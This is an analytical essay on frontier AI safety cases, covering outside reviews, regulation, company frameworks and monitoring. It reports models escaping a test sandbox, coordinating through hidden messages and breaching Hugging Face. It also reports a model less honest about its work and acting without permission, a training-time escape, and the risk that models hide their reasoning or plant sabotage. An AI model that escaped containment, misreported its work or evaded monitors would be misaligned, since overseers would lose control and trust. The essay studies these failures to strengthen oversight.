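In the last review, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. In March, METR had similarly said that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

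The record of public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement means that the risk now looks low, not that Anthropic had shown this before the release. A reader who saw only "agree" in a summary could easily confuse the two. METR's rating scale makes this confusion more likely, because an issue counts as "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. An argument can therefore have serious gaps but no critical issues if other evidence supports its conclusion.

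Weeks of uneventful use are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can't do the work of a research team, but much weaker evidence that it isn't secretly sabotaging one. If a model could automate a whole field of research, one of its many users would probably have noticed within months, but a backdoor hidden for its successor to use would leave no public sign.

### Errors that only access could reveal

At the start of its first review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look harmless, since such rewards could teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

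The team that reviewed DeepMind's case could not have found this error or the miscounted survey answer, because finding either required private information. METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and this made it suspect that others had undetected errors.

In exchange for access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and in 2026 Anthropic could veto publication of the reviews. The veto is less worrying because METR was allowed to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR still wants the developer to have a say only over redactions. In its March review, METR rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information about training. METR (2026) published one version of that review covering the report it first received and another covering the revised report, so readers can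 see which problems Anthropic fixed.

METR also has to rely on the developer's honesty, and a developer that wanted to mislead it might well succeed. METR tried to check Anthropic's answers to its list by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had spoken to only one when the first review came out. It also could not verify Anthropic's figures for how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

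The structured review found a different kind of weakness by checking whether each term was defined, whether each step had a warrant and whether anything could fall outside the argument. METR usually asks whether it believes a claim, so it can miss a step that has no warrant. The first sabotage report listed nine pathways to catastrophe, and the second listed eight, omitting leaks that sabotage the developer. METR agreed both times that low risk on every listed pathway meant low sabotage risk overall. Under Assurance 2.0, Anthropic would have needed a separate argument that the list was complete.

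The structured method took four person-months for one round of comments on one argument. METR's three reviews took about ten, three and seven weeks, including repeated questions and revisions. Either would be hard to fit in before a launch if companies release new models every few months. The first notes from DeepMind's reviewers suggest a quicker way to begin. A few experienced people could each spend a day reading the case alone, and the full analysis could wait until the developer had fixed the problems they found.

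A third method is for outsiders to make their own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covers the risk that AI agents inside a company start to operate without its permission. An assessor who isn't responding to a developer's argument is less likely to overlook what that argument leaves out. But the assessor still needs the developer's information, and the developer doesn't have to write down why it thinks its system is safe.

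### What Anthropic has since disclosed

Some corrections come from the developer. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The change is small, but a claim that the whole system had withstood an attack would have needed different evidence.

Anthropic published its next general risk report in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Its best task-based tests of automated research had reached their limit, so it was less sure that this risk was still low. Another blog post, *Anthropic Risk Report*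 (thezvi, 2026), lists further disclosures, including that grading had put considerable pressure on models' written reasoning and that some agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

METR had first asked about pressure on the reasoning in 2025, so an outside review can find a problem without preventing it from coming back. The unmonitored agents matter especially for the sabotage reports, because the claim that a model can't get past monitoring doesn't support a safety case for agents that aren't monitored.

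### Whether the people who decide understand the case

Reviewers can improve a safety case without improving the release decision if the executive who approves the release doesn't understand the case. AI tools make this lack of understanding more likely, because they can produce a case that looks coherent but that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check for that understanding and tries it on two examples.

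Their method has two parts. The first is a document that explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, is based on facts, and agrees with what other people know. It also lists the simplifications, with an assessment of whether each is true enough for the purpose. For example, DeepMind's case treated a model as either able or unable to scheme, although a model could be partly able.

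In the second part, the decision-maker claims to understand four things: the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. They have to be able to explain each one, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, which makes twenty combinations to test. A suitable question for an executive might be, "What would happen to the conclusion if the testers had used poor tools?" Decision-makers also have to write down what they don't understand and whether it matters.

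For the trial, Barrett and colleagues invented a company that sells robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They started from DeepMind's scheming case but withdrew its premise about human oversight. They also considered what happens if the company detects a problem and takes the agent offline after customers have bought robots containing the agent's code. As a harder test, they applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI.

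In both examples, the researchers were able to write the documents, and looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the argument as well as the paperwork. But they analysed the roles themselves, and nobody took the tests they devised for decision-makers, so it is still unknown whether a real executive would pass, or whether one who passed would make better decisions.

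## What developers and regulators require, and when a case must be reopened

An executive who understands a safety case can still ignore it unless a law or the company's own rules attach consequences to it. Few laws do yet, and most detailed requirements are promises that companies can change. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring that claims hold under varied conditions, though it lets developers choose many of those conditions.

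### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how to fulfil these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

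Signatories' evaluations must have internal validity (the result isn't a product of flaws in the test), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (another team can obtain the same result). Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could manage and the tools that users will have. GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores would be poor evidence by this standard, because the official harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's products keep.

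Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and bypassed safeguards. The code sets no figure for the margin, so two companies with the same scores could reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the European and Californian rules. Under the framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Both practices rightly make an inability argument harder to sustain. OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which is effectively an expiry clause. But it uses a "holistic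 judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders can't work out which test result would have changed the decision.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Developers write most of the framework's content, so the law mainly requires them to keep their own commitments. OpenAI has asked the state to also require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

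Illinois will require audits from 2028. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, and it wants mandatory national rules. But Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can currently confirm that the system a developer tested is the one the public uses, or that the test transcripts are complete. Some software makers solve a similar problem by giving each component a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. Without an equivalent for AI, an auditor has to take the developer's word that the model hasn't changed since the tests.

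### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's newest guidelines concern training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers would make the safety argument earlier, while they can still change the model, as Feakins and colleagues want. However, the guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

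Developers who follow the guidelines would track whether a model recognises tests and set "blocking thresholds", presumably levels at which the run can't continue. This helps only if they can measure recognition. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 but identified more of them when asked, so a threshold based on mentions would have favoured the more aware model. The guidelines would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, which removes one reason for the model to make that reasoning look innocent.

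IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a proposal by OpenAI in which several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A veto lets one reviewer stop a run that the majority supports, but all the reviewers work for the same company and may feel the same pressure to go ahead. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it moved from launch to launch.

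OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development only for models at its highest danger level, "Critical". In November 2026, OpenAI described a broader process, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model to behave well. Later it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each review needs different evidence, because a test of the laboratory's isolation doesn't show how an agent will behave when it has access to employees' files.

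Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in effect since February 2026, relies on regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety work. Anthropic must explain its overall assessment of the risk, but it largely decides for itself how varied the tests must be. It also weakened its earlier promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has similarly kept the option of adjusting its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model. A safety case that failed could therefore pass later with the same evidence if a rival's release led the company to change its requirements.

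Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties reviews to critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Alert thresholds are meant to warn staff before a model reaches such a level. Since September 2025, the company has promised a safety case review before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also promises a review before large-scale internal use.

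Common standards could reduce how much each company decides for itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can support a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and halt development if it can't. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares the scheme to braking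 only at the edge of a cliff.

Requiring a case before training continues partly answers the point about the cliff, because the company would have to stop earlier. The objection about compelling cases is more serious. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research even though it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so a careful reviewer can approve a conclusion that the case didn't establish.

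### How a safety case expires

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes safety assurance as work that continues until the system is decommissioned. Signatories of the EU code must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe its justification no longer holds. The triggers include changes to the model, its tools or its use, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods. If a developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before the changed model reaches the market. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

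A safety case can expire when a new version of the model comes out, because the new version may behave worse than the old one. In one of OpenAI's tests with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the target it had permission to attack. Less than a month after Astra's launch, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the decline, citing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, pressed ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

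A safety case that assumed Astra's good results also applied to the next version would have been wrong. OpenAI found the problem by testing again, but retesting can find only the kinds of misbehaviour that the tests cover. The company hopes to train future models from the same base model, so reviewers of those models will have to ask whether the new training removed the problem or only made it harder to detect.

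A model can also behave very differently in a new deployment even if its weights stay the same. After its models broke out of a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during that test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. If the rate with this production setup were 1 in 10,000, one run on each of the test's 898 tasks would produce 0.09 break-ins on average, compared with about nine or more without the setup. Clean results with the production setup would therefore give little reason to trust the same model in a laboratory that ran it without that setup.

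New tools give a model opportunities to misbehave that earlier tests didn't include. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can give models used internally access to more of the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. Even if a model behaved perfectly in a sandbox, it would have had no chance there to leak a colleague's message.

Better elicitation is the hardest trigger to notice because neither the system nor its use has to change, and some proposed rules for reviewing safeguards could miss it. OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. But Jakub Pachocki,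 OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A new technique of that kind could make a model more dangerous without moving its perplexity past the limit, and only the other evaluations could then reopen the case.

### Dynamic safety cases

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a way to automate some of these revisions in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In other industries, engineers mostly write a safety case before deployment and update it by hand, which is too slow and expensive for systems that change as often as AI models do. The proposal borrows two methods from self-driving vehicles: writing the argument in a form that software can check for consistency whenever something changes, and attaching safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold,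 and when the measurement crosses the threshold, someone has to review the claim.

For example, a developer might claim that its model answers fewer than 1% of malicious requests, measure that share in a sample of real traffic, and set the threshold at 0.8%. If the share rises to 0.9%, the claim is still true, but the software marks it for review, along with every claim that depends on it. This gives the developer some time to act before the claim becomes false.

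Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They left open whether the original argument was correct. This is a large gap, because nobody can attach an indicator to an unstated assumption.

Parts of the idea now exist in practice, whether or not the proposal inspired them. OpenAI's governance framework covers the conditions under which a justification would no longer hold. Under its training guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The developer should also be able to find every use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data for another model or grades for that model's answers. According to IT之家, OpenAI has a "Control Room" that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But stopping a run doesn't by itself reopen the safety case. In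 a dynamic safety case, the alert would also mark the claims it contradicts, so nobody could use the old argument to justify restarting the run.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out how well they could hack. The safety of the tests therefore depended heavily on the claim that the isolated test environment would contain the models. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment, but the models combined previously unknown flaws in a service connected to it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

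The breach was a rebutting defeater for the containment claim, but that claim already had weaker support than it seemed to. Testing a sandbox shows that it withstands the attacks the testers try. This sandbox had to withstand models whose hacking ability the tests run inside it were supposed to measure, so OpenAI couldn't be sure those tests were safe to run without knowing their results. The models also found a way to leave one another messages, so the sandbox had to contain many agents that pooled their discoveries. OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring models' reasoning, but its monitors did not cover these tests and so provided no additional support.

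The difficulty of the test also mattered. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. OpenAI's investigators concluded that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they went on. Evidence from solvable tasks would therefore have been a poor guide to how the models would behave on this test.

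OpenAI missed chances to reopen the containment claim before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed without the company asking whether the environment could still contain these models. Those leading the response did not know about the earlier observations. By 8 July the agents had found another way out. The company discovered what they were doing only after a security alert on 19 July.

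The main model behind the breach was for internal research, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to any of the models involved. A safety case written just before release would have come too late. Buhl and colleagues had argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

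On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because of the incident and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking skills. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company trained and tested smaller models for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no threshold for how much evidence would be enough. The company strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

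The new containment claim soon failed as well. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The renewed argument also relied on monitoring, which worked this time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

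### What a replay can show

OpenAI also ran the recorded July activity through its expanded monitoring system. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence that the recordings contained enough signs of trouble and that the new system can pick them up quickly. OpenAI can repeat it after every update to check that the monitors still catch behaviour they caught before.

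The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. If the system used in the replay included those improvements, OpenAI was testing it on an example that had helped to shape it. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the monitoring, whereas live agents that knew about it might hide their plans. Even without these problems, one success in one trial is little evidence. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to track records would give a two-thirds probability that the next attempt succeeds, and only if the next incident resembles the last.

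Replaying a single incident also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would pass. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless runs and the company carries out 100,000 of them a day. Responders would receive 100 false alerts a day, which would take 50 hours to check at 30 minutes each. People who spend their days dismissing false alerts may well dismiss the real one, and the replay can't show whether they would have.

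Learning from known failures can still make models safer in new situations. OpenAI built new adversarial tests from the failures of a model that works on long tasks, and found that improving the model's performance on those tests made it behave more safely in real use.

The September escape is better evidence about the monitoring than the replay, because it happened live and in a way that was new to the monitors. But OpenAI may know about it only because the monitors caught it, and an escape they missed might not be on record. To measure how often the monitors miss escapes, OpenAI would have to stage some that the monitors' designers haven't seen, hide them among ordinary runs, and count the misses and false alarms.
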